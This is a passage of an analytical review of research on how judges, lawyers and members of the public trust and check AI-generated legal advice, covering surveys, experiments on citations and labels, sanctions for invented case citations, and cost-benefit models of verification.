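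The strongest evidence comes from the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw an algorithm's risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges who saw no score. Three studies found that judges often overrode the algorithm. In Virginia, the algorithm's influence on sentencing fell over time, although research on complacency would predict that people rely more on a machine as they get used to it.

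The 70% probably includes cases where the judge already agreed with the score. Frequent overrides don't prove good judgment either. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended and others made worse ones. Judges also have reason to disagree with the tools. When one defendant will reoffend or miss court and another won't, the main bail scores rank the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

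Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left tools that draft documents out of their review, and there are reasons to doubt that its findings apply to them. A bail judge forms a view of the defendant and can reject a risk score in a moment, but a judge who doubts a paragraph of legal analysis has to research the point and write a replacement. A draft also gives reasons, where a score gives only a number or a category, and those reasons may persuade a judge who had no firm view. Judges would probably resist a chatbot that told them which side should win, much as they resist risk scores, but they have less protection against a false quotation in an otherwise sensible draft.

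Judges can override AI advice only if they know they are getting it. In Georgia the false cases reached the judge in a lawyer's draft, and in New Jersey the intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The study is old and covers only one kind of decision, but it suggests that judges who are sceptical of an algorithm may defer to a person they work with every day. If so, they would also trust AI text submitted under that person's name.

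## Do members of the public trust AI legal advice too much?

Unlike judges, most members of the public would struggle to look up the law when they doubt an AI answer, and a growing number take their legal problems to a chatbot. In the UK, the charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot to discuss it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. The participants came from an online panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age.

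*A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice*, by Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues (2024), found that few people used chatbots for legal advice. But 45% thought they probably would in future, ranging from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports that people in the JUSTICE survey commonly asked chatbots to explain jargon, draft complaints, reassure them and check what their lawyers had told them. Those who check a lawyer's advice with a chatbot must think the chatbot might be right where the lawyer is wrong. But New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that chatbot users were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or another advice charity, so many of them weren't treating the chatbot's answers as final.

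### AI advice against lawyers' advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on this question, which tested 288 people in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 short legal problems, six each in traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on a Reddit forum. In one, a landlord who promised that dogs were allowed threatens to evict a tenant for keeping one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered each problem in a paragraph, and so did three lawyers, one for each field.

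In the first experiment, 100 people read one answer to each problem, nine by the AI and nine by a lawyer. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer. Everyone knew that the answers came from both sources, but only half saw the source of each one. The second experiment repeated the hidden-source version with 78 new people.

| Experiment | Source | People | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
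|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | Shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | Hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. The difference was small but statistically significant in both experiments, and it was almost half as large in the second. When labels showed the source, the difference was only 0.12 points, which could easily be due to chance. Labelling seems to have made people more willing to act on the lawyers' advice without making them less willing to act on the AI's, although the evidence that it changed the difference is weak.

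All six averages were high, which is arguably more worrying than the gap between them. After reading one paragraph about an unfamiliar legal problem, people said they would be fairly confident acting on it, whoever wrote it.

### What a score of 0.59 means

In the third experiment, 110 people read the same kind of mixture and rated each answer from 1 (definitely written by AI) to 6 (definitely written by a lawyer). Schneiders and colleagues scored the participants' performance by the area under the curve, which was 0.59.

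The score is the probability that a participant rated a random answer from a lawyer as more likely to be lawyer-written than a random answer from the AI, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly would give 1. Each participant saw nine answers of each kind, which makes 81 possible pairs. The average participant ranked about 48 of them correctly, compared with 40 or 41 by guessing.

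The advantage over guessing is real but slight. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.18, but with only 18 answers each, guessing alone would produce one of about 0.14. The experiment therefore can't show whether some people are much better than others at spotting AI text.

The score also doesn't measure whether people can spot bad advice. Someone could correctly identify every AI-written answer and still accept all the wrong ones. The same method would measure over-reliance if participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct and researchers compared the ratings of right and wrong answers. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the AI's or the lawyers' advice was accurate.

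In some problems, the AI and the lawyer gave answers that can't both be right. In one, a council has told a homeowner that a coloured metal fence needs permission and that only plain timber will do. The AI advised complying. The lawyer said the national rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, unless the building is listed or is in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner outside those exceptions who followed the AI would have given up a fence they were entitled to build. They would probably never find out, and the mistake wouldn't appear in any court record.

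### Does complicated language persuade?

The AI's answers averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers', but were harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a readability scale based on sentence and word length, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. A score of around 60 or above counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, told Lawyers Weekly, in *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*, that people may like the AI's conciseness and how sophisticated its language seems.

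That is plausible but untested. The researchers left the answers' length and complexity unchanged to keep them realistic, so the AI's answers differed from the lawyers' in several ways at once. The lawyers also hedged. The one who answered the dog question called the tenant's main argument "a hard argument to make", which may be honest but doesn't inspire confidence. Because only one lawyer answered the questions in each field, one person's awkward style could have lowered the ratings for a third of the problems.

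There are other reasons to be cautious about this preference. GPT-4o is now several generations old. Preferring AI advice is a mistake only if the advice is worse, and in Stone and colleagues' later study, law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors and flagged fewer of them as harmful. Finally, participants risk nothing by rating an answer 7 out of 9. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity. They liked advice from ChatGPT-5.5 more than advice from another person, but neither changed how they split the money. Legal advice may have more influence, since people usually know how generous they want to be but don't know when an appeal is due.

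### What people do after asking

The Princeton thesis *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025) surveyed more than 900 people about their actual use of chatbots. About 21% had used one for legal advice, and the vast majority of those found the advice credible and acted on it. These answers are better evidence of reliance than ratings based on an imaginary problem, but they depend on people's memories and don't show how much of the advice was wrong.

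The thesis also included an experiment in which participants read a legal scenario, said what they would do, discussed it with a chatbot and then judged its advice. Beforehand, one group read a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, three groups read warnings of different strengths, and a fifth group read neither. The marketing claim did not significantly raise trust, and the warnings did not significantly lower it. Each group had perhaps 180 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. The stronger warnings did show a slight but inconclusive effect.

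In late 2023, students in a Stanford Law School (2024) class interviewed 43 adults and watched them use chatbots, about half over Zoom and half in the lobby of a California family courthouse. Each participant imagined coming home to an eviction notice, then chose ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat to help them deal with it. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 out of 6 before they used it to 3.4 afterwards.

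They reached that verdict after an average of just 1.6 prompts. One participant typed only "renters rights". Some people who said they distrusted the tool still accepted specific facts from it without question, such as the number of days' notice an ordinance required. Other participants said the answers "sounded legit" or that "it's hard for AI to do wrong". Bard had a button that ran a web search to check its answer, but nobody used it.

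But when the students asked what participants would do next, the most common choice was to call or write to someone, and continuing the chat was generally among the least popular. An unchecked answer does less harm if the person then calls a legal aid office than if they file something in court. The interviews are a small sample from the first year of widespread chatbot use, and no participant was actually facing eviction. They are most useful for showing that people can give an AI a low trust score and still accept a particular fact from it uncritically.

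People with real legal problems describe something similar. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI on their own legal matters. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned checking the output independently, although other writers may have checked without saying so. Most of the posts (77%) involved drafting a document. Of the 133 posts about a dispute with an identifiable type of opponent, 53 described a good outcome that the writer credited at least partly to AI, and five described a bad one. These numbers surely overstate how well people fared, because people enjoy posting about their victories, and someone who missed a deadline because of a chatbot may not know that the chatbot caused it.

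This evidence shows that many people readily accept AI legal advice and do little to check it. It is still unknown whether they accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. Williams found no apparent research on whether self-represented litigants can judge AI legal writing, and no published experiment seems to have given members of the public both correct and incorrect legal answers and recorded which they accepted.

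### When the alternative is no advice

Relying on an unchecked answer can be reasonable if nothing better is available. Low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a figure Owens and colleagues cite from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. In England and Wales, about 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional support, according to *Regulation and standards not designed with AI in mind* (Today's Wills and Probate). People without lawyers often face opponents who have them. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom notes that people defending themselves are often up against banks and other institutions. He adds that rules allowing only lawyers to give legal advice protect quality but can also protect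 lawyers' incomes.

The argument can be made more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Let *G* be what a person gains by acting on a right answer and *L* what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with having no advice. Acting on the answer is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person is better off ignoring it only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 95%, a wrong answer would have to do more than 19 times as much harm. In some disputes, doing nothing is also dangerous, so a wrong answer adds less harm. For example, a tenant who ignores an eviction notice may lose their home anyway.

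For some tasks, this argument is very strong. One Reddit user sent a landlord a formal letter that cited the relevant law, and the landlord waived a fee within minutes. If the letter had misstated the law, the landlord would probably have refused. Someone who sends such a letter without checking it is still relying too much on AI if the legal claim is false, but the risk is reasonable.

The 92% figure combines problems that got no help with problems that got too little, so it doesn't show that the alternative to a chatbot is always no help at all. Someone who already has a little help, such as a court's self-help desk or a charity's website, could end up worse off by switching to a chatbot. The JUSTICE survey suggests that many people use both.

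### What errors cost people without lawyers

The argument for relying on AI assumes that *p* is as high for a layperson as for a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) disputes this. People without training tend to ask questions that leave out important facts or contain a mistaken theory of the law, which makes wrong answers more likely. They are also the least able to notice the errors, especially if the answer agrees with what they already believed.

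For example, one of Schneiders and colleagues' traffic problems referred to "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated this name and based its advice on it. The lawyer worked out that the notice probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that Act prohibits. Newer models may well catch that mistake, but their advice can't account for a fact the user leaves out unless they prompt the user for it.

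Chatbots often don't ask users for important facts about their legal problems, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 65 court decisions about non-lawyers who gave legal help into conversations and ran them with 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each. After a car accident, for example, some chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only what seems most serious to them. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing lawyer thought it was most important to find out whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house or would do better with time to sell it.

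Newer chatbots also gave significantly more advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers, which applies the law to the user's own situation. Overall, 58.4% of the responses contained such advice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave it 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in its published principles for its models, though the two models also differ in other ways. Most responses (81.0%) still suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but the typical model did so 12.6 percentage points less often in its second reply than in its first.

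The 58.4% doesn't measure errors, because advice can be correct even when only a lawyer may give it. The four reviewers also compared the chatbots with competent lawyers, which is the wrong comparison for someone who can't get a lawyer. Escher and colleagues reasonably argue that asserting chatbots are better than nothing isn't enough, but their study doesn't show that chatbots are worse than nothing.

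Court outcomes come closer to testing this. *The New Pro Se* compared complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories of federal case. Courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others, and plaintiffs with AI-style complaints were no more likely to win. AI may have made the complaints worse, such as by padding them with irrelevant citations. Or it may have enabled people with weaker claims to sue, and their complaints would have failed anyway. The AI-style complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Someone who sues with a chatbot's help and loses has spent money and months on the case, but may never have had a claim they could win.

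Confidence can make a wrong answer harder to correct. In National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, the Canadian judge Steven Hinkley writes that litigants used to arrive with imperfect results from their own web searches. Now some arrive with a conclusion, can't explain how they reached it, and wait for him to agree. Even after he overcomes their confidence, they often can't follow his explanation of what went wrong. Hinkley says he has no data, and litigants were confidently wrong long before chatbots. But if he is right, a bad answer can also keep people from benefiting from good advice they receive later.

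### Brownfield's sanction

Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes a worker named Brownfield who represented himself in an employment case. He filed citations that AI had invented, and the court fined him. He asked the court to cancel the fine, saying he had no legal background. The report mentions more than a dozen similar employment suits, but says AI has improved some workers' court papers.

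Brownfield's excuse is stronger for some errors than for others. He didn't need legal training to find out that a case didn't exist. Searching for its name on CourtListener is free and takes a minute or two. But he may have had no reason to search, because a list of properly formatted cases doesn't look like something a computer would make up. He might also have misread an empty result. Steven Schwartz, a practising lawyer, assumed in *Mata* that a missing case was unpublished, and a layperson has even more reason to suppose a free website is incomplete.

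A self-represented litigant's lack of legal training matters much more when an AI misdescribes real cases than when it invents them. The litigant can learn from a single page of instructions how to check quickly that a case exists, but not how to work out what the court decided and whether that is still the law.

His case also shows that AI help isn't always better than nothing. Whatever the AI contributed to the rest of his papers, the invented citations left him worse off than if he had cited no cases. If he had described in his own words what his employer did, the result might have been a poor legal document, but he wouldn't have been fined for false citations.

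Chatbot users have fewer options for redress than people harmed by a lawyer's bad advice, who can complain to a regulator or sue for malpractice. *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, from the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, supports wider use of AI but identifies complaints and redress as one of the areas where protection is weakest. In the United States, *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI* may settle whether a chatbot can practise law. The plaintiff is the user's opponent, an insurer, which alleges that ChatGPT advised a woman who had made a claim against the company and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

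## When do people check an AI answer, and when do they stop?

Checking an AI answer takes time, and the check often finds nothing wrong. On average, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is now the chance that the answer contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of checking. Williams divides the risk in much the same way, into how often a tool fails, how severe the failure is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm.

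Suppose a brief contains 20 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If looking them all up takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300, and exposes the problem 95% of the time when there is one, checking is worthwhile if filing a brief with false citations would cost more than about $950.

A lawyer pays a penalty like the $5,000 in *Mata* only if somebody notices the false case. If one in ten briefs with a false case led to that penalty, the average loss from such a brief would be $500, and the lawyer would spend $300 of time on checking to save about $160. A lawyer who thought only about fines could therefore decide to take the risk. But harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation can make *L* much larger, and the professional duty to check doesn't depend on this calculation.

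*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs, because courts have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This is plausible for many lawyers, but the paper supports it with examples of sanctions and court orders. These show that lawyers have more reason to check, but they don't show how many do.

The chance that a check catches an error (*d*) depends on the kind of error. Looking up the citations in an answer won't reveal a case the answer omitted, so *d* is zero and the check is useless however large the loss would be. Checking for misstated holdings takes more effort (*c*), because someone has to read the opinions. Almost every check takes more effort for self-represented litigants than for lawyers and is less likely to catch an error, because they have access to fewer databases and have less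 training. They may therefore have less reason to check even when they have more to lose.

Nobody can estimate these values very precisely. A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams objects that existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily users detect them. In practice, people have to go by impressions, such as how authoritative the answer looks and whether the tool was right last time.

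### Labels and brands

Experimental evidence suggests that the label "AI" makes people slightly more careful. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text was identical, but some participants believed that AI had written it and others believed that it came from an ordinary search. On average, people who thought the text came from AI trusted it less, clicked on it more and spent longer on it.

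The effect on trust was the least secure of these findings because it was the only main result whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral re-analysed the data with a different method. The queries also weren't about law, and people can spend longer on a page without verifying it.

Labeling advice as expert may have the opposite effect. In Schneiders and colleagues' experiment, labels seemed to make people more willing to act on the lawyers' answers. However, the experiment measured willingness to act and gave people no chance to check the answers.

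The evidence on trusted legal brands is self-reported. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), some lawyers in the early sanctions cases said they had thought of the chatbot as something like Westlaw. If they were telling the truth, they had extended their trust in a curated database to a tool that resembled it only in answering the same kind of question.

A lawyer may be right to trust a specialist legal tool more than a general chatbot. In Magesh and colleagues' tests, the specialist tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which is a good reason to check their answers less, though not to stop checking. No published experiment seems to have shown lawyers the same memo under a Westlaw logo and a ChatGPT logo to measure how much the brand discourages checking.

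### Technical language and citations

The evidence that legal-sounding language discourages checking is observational. Owens and colleagues concluded from 153 Reddit posts that people usually acted on AI advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. This is a reasonable interpretation of the posts, but the study had no comparison group that received the same advice in plain words. Many people who didn't mention checking may also have had no practical way to do it, however the answer sounded.

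The checks people did describe varied in quality. In 15 of the posts (9.8%), the writer had put the question to several AI models, and one writer had made them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but models sometimes make the same error, as they did in Demir's test. In 30 discussions, people asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. Some of those users may have known the law, but the person asking had little way to tell which ones.

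Two experiments have found that simply including citations raises trust in an answer. One of them, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), also recorded whether people looked at the citations. Its 303 participants could each ask any ten questions, and GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

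Participants trusted answers more when they included citations, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They checked citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%), although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. The 9.77% figure overstates real checking, because moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address counted as a check, even if the participant never opened the page. However, participants received two dollars whether or not the answers were right, so they had little reason to check.

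People who checked also reported less trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, which fits the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants could look at a citation before they rated the answer, so seeing an irrelevant web address might have caused the doubt. Li and Aral similarly found that people who trusted AI results more spent less time evaluating them. Both findings are correlations, even though they come from randomised experiments, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people's level of trust.

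Citations are a particular problem in law because they are often the part of an answer that most needs checking. A lawyer can use them to verify the answer, but they also make it look as if someone has already checked it.

### Deadlines and rewards

In their own accounts, lawyers often blame unchecked filings on time pressure. Shaw and Nave ran the most relevant experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and let participants consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

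*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who chose to consult an AI assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

Shaw and Nave put participants under time pressure in their second experiment. In the third, they paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on how they had done. These changes affected overall accuracy, but wrong AI answers still reduced it in every condition. Deadlines may well make over-reliance worse, but people evidently accept wrong answers without them too. In the formula's terms, payment raised *L* and feedback gave people better information about *p*, but neither eliminated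 over-reliance.

Participants could check a puzzle answer by thinking for a minute, whereas a lawyer has to find and read a source. This makes it more worrying that people accepted wrong answers to the puzzles. But lawyers also have a professional duty and a licence to protect, which give them a stronger reason to check than small payments for puzzles do.

AI advice may also remove the sense of not knowing that usually prompts people to look something up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A lawyer who doesn't know whether bankruptcy pauses a filing deadline would normally keep researching until they found out, but once a chatbot has given an answer, they may no longer notice that they don't know.

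### Past success and past errors

Research on automation predicts that people check less after a run of correct answers, but the evidence about AI answers is mostly observational. Li and Aral found that frequent users of generative AI trusted AI search results more than other people did. Those users could have come to trust AI through good experiences, but it is just as likely that they used it more because they already trusted it.

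John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across AI-generated false citations several times reported checking AI citations against a reliable source more often than those who never had. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 160 students in the first group averaged 4.2 and the 80 in the second averaged 2.8. The other 140 had come across false citations occasionally.

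John and colleagues suggest that students learn to check AI answers after being misled by them. They point out that their survey can't establish this, because they questioned the students only once and don't know which came first. The opposite explanation is at least as good, since people discover that a citation is false by checking it.

Two students might each receive 100 citations, four of them false. One checks 90 and will probably find three or four of the false ones, while the other checks ten and has about a two-in-three chance of finding none. The survey would record several encounters for the first student and most likely none for the second, even though their answers were equally bad and neither changed their checking habits.

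The gap could also exist because more conscientious students might both check more and remember more errors, or because students who use AI heavily have more chances to see it fail. The study used a convenience sample, and the checking scores are the students' own estimates. Knowing the risk didn't always lead students to check. Although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings, 52.6% said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes".

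An experiment outside law gives some reason to doubt that errors reliably teach people to check. Temple Law School's *Why Does My Lawyer Brain Defer to AI?* quotes the researcher Philipp Brauner on a study in which people played a business simulation with an automated adviser. Players could clearly notice when the adviser malfunctioned, but most hardly changed how they used it. They had no clients or judges to answer to, so an embarrassing error in legal practice may leave a stronger impression. A better test for law would give students a legal exercise, show a random half of them an invented case early on, and count how many later citations each group looked up.

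### Questioning AI in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied people's ordinary conversations with AI rather than running an experiment or survey. They examined 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. Most were not about law. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

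An AI model sorted these replies by whether the user checked the answer ("What is your source?"), challenged it by saying it was wrong, or carried on as if they accepted it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "check" or "challenge" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

The 28.7% is a poor estimate of how often people verify answers. In one way it is too low, because people who opened another website and were satisfied look the same in the data as people who simply accepted the answer. In other ways it is too high. It counts asking a chatbot "Are you sure?", which is the same kind of check Steven Schwartz made when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It also leaves out answers that received no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which is often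 the one a person acts on. The study therefore can't show what people did when checking mattered most.

Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address for users to inspect in only 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Their software sometimes flagged such wording by mistake, and a rough correction lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1.

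Users questioned answers that appealed to authority slightly more than other answers, the opposite of what we would expect if such appeals simply discouraged checking. But chatbots may appeal to authority most when a claim is controversial, and people would question those claims anyway. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Users were also much more likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one. About three-quarters of this effect remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of it reflects differences between conversations, such as the user, the task or the quality of the answers. Only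 a small part could come from one challenge leading to the next, for example because finding an error puts people on guard.

### What lawyers say about trust

Lawyers report considerable scepticism about AI but use it anyway. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* describes a survey by Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* covers UK lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) covers attorneys in law firms and in-house legal departments.

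| Survey | People | What they said about trust | What they said they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon Legal | More than 250 | 20% had high trust in AI legal work; 42% had little or none | 67% had overridden or corrected AI output |
| LexisNexis, mid-2026 | 543 | 81% were more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources; 83% worried about inaccurate output | 74% used AI at least weekly |
| Law360, November 2025 to January 2026 | 506 | 51% of frequent users at law firms felt positive, down from 73% a year earlier | 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least weekly |

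None of these organisations is neutral. LexisNexis, which also owns Law360, sells AI tools grounded in its own legal sources, so the 81% figure supports its marketing. Paragon Legal supplies lawyers to companies and may benefit if people believe AI needs human supervision. The results may still be accurate, but they deserve less weight than those of an independent survey with a random sample.

A lawyer who distrusts a tool can still sensibly use it for a first draft and check every line. In the Paragon survey, 58% said they wouldn't be comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator, which suggests that many lawyers set limits on how they use AI. The surveys can't show whether lawyers keep to those limits, because nobody compared their survey answers with their work.

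The 67% who had corrected AI output must have caught at least one error, which is some evidence of checking, but not much, because frequent users will probably receive an error even if errors are rare. If 2% of a tool's outputs contained an error, a lawyer who used it 100 times would have an 87% chance of receiving at least one. Some of the remaining third may rarely use AI, and others may have received errors without noticing. The figure also doesn't show how many errors the 67% missed.

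The share of lawyers who feel more comfortable with legally grounded tools rose from 65% in early 2024 to 81%, while the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 57% to 83%. LexisNexis takes this as a sign that lawyers doubt the quality of the underlying sources. Publicity about sanctioned lawyers seems an equally good explanation, because it would make lawyers both more worried about errors and keener on tools that promise fewer of them. The 81% may be well calibrated or too trusting, depending on whether they still check the answers.

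The fall in enthusiasm that Law360 found may also partly reflect lawyers becoming more frequent users of AI. Positive feelings fell among frequent users (three or more times a week) and among less frequent users, from 38% to 16% in the second group. But the share of law-firm attorneys who were frequent users rose from 27% to 47%. If the more enthusiastic of the less frequent users became frequent users, but were still less enthusiastic than the existing ones, both groups' averages would fall without anyone changing their mind. Some lawyers have probably become more sceptical too, but we can't tell how many from the two surveys alone.

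Senior lawyers worry about their colleagues' habits as well. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a report by Positive Group, a behavioural consultancy that interviewed 16 leaders of commercial law firms. The report warns that lawyers, especially junior ones, treat AI as a definitive authority. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a small group, and Positive Group has an incentive to find behavioural problems because it advises firms on them.

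### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers have to check everything AI produces, they may save no time by using it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. The argument amounts to a subtraction:

net value = time saved in producing the work − time spent checking it.

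Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, proposes this paradox because AI models don't understand whether a statement is true, users can't see how the models reached it, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to clients and courts, so they can't simply accept a known rate of error. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds that the more people trust AI, the more serious its mistakes become and the more important it is to check its answers.

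An in-house legal leader told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output can take as long as writing the document. But nearly three-quarters of the law-firm attorneys who use AI told Law360 that it makes their work easier. Both are self-reports, and some of the Law360 attorneys may find their work easier because they don't check the AI's output properly.

The best reply to Yuvaraj is that lawyers had to check their work before AI existed. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in a Canadian online legal magazine, points out that they already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and one another's drafts. It argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. Only the extra checking that AI requires should be subtracted from its value, so the time a lawyer spends reading a case doesn't count if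 they would have to read it before citing it anyway.

A lawyer who commented on the critique replied that AI does create extra work. Cases in a textbook or a citation index are real, but someone who looks for an invented case may need a long time to be sure that it doesn't exist. How much this matters depends on the error rate. If ruling out a false case and finding a replacement takes half an hour, a 25% error rate in a brief with 20 citations would add two and a half hours of work, and a 2% rate would add 12 minutes. The largest average saving in the 2023 trial of GPT-4 with law students was 39 minutes, on the complaint. On these assumptions, false citations would have taken more time than AI saved with the earliest ChatGPT models, but wouldn't with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

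Yuvaraj's claim that the work of checking rises in step with efficiency is too strong as a general rule, because an AI that drafts the same brief twice as fast doesn't double the number of cases to read. AI can still add to the work if it cites more cases than the lawyer would have, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document.

The paradox is strongest for omissions in legal research, which the commenter also mentions, because finding them means repeating much of the research. It is much weaker for AI summaries of contracts, because checking a summary against the contract usually takes less time than writing one.

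## Do warnings, hedged wording and confidence scores help?

If people won't check every answer, developers could tell them which answers most need checking. A chatbot can hedge its wording, display a confidence score or a standing warning, or decline to answer. A useful signal makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many right ones.

Most experiments on these signals used medical questions, trivia or puzzles, and none of the experiments below recruited lawyers. They are better evidence of how people respond to a signal than of how much it would help in legal work.

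### What models know and what users think they know

Developers can often read a model's confidence as the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. They showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam-style and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

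Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates by the probability that a random right answer received a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one (the area under the curve). The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 they would get by guessing.

People's estimates were also much further from the truth on average. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people would probably be less overconfident in everyday use. But on the same questions, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than people's estimates did.

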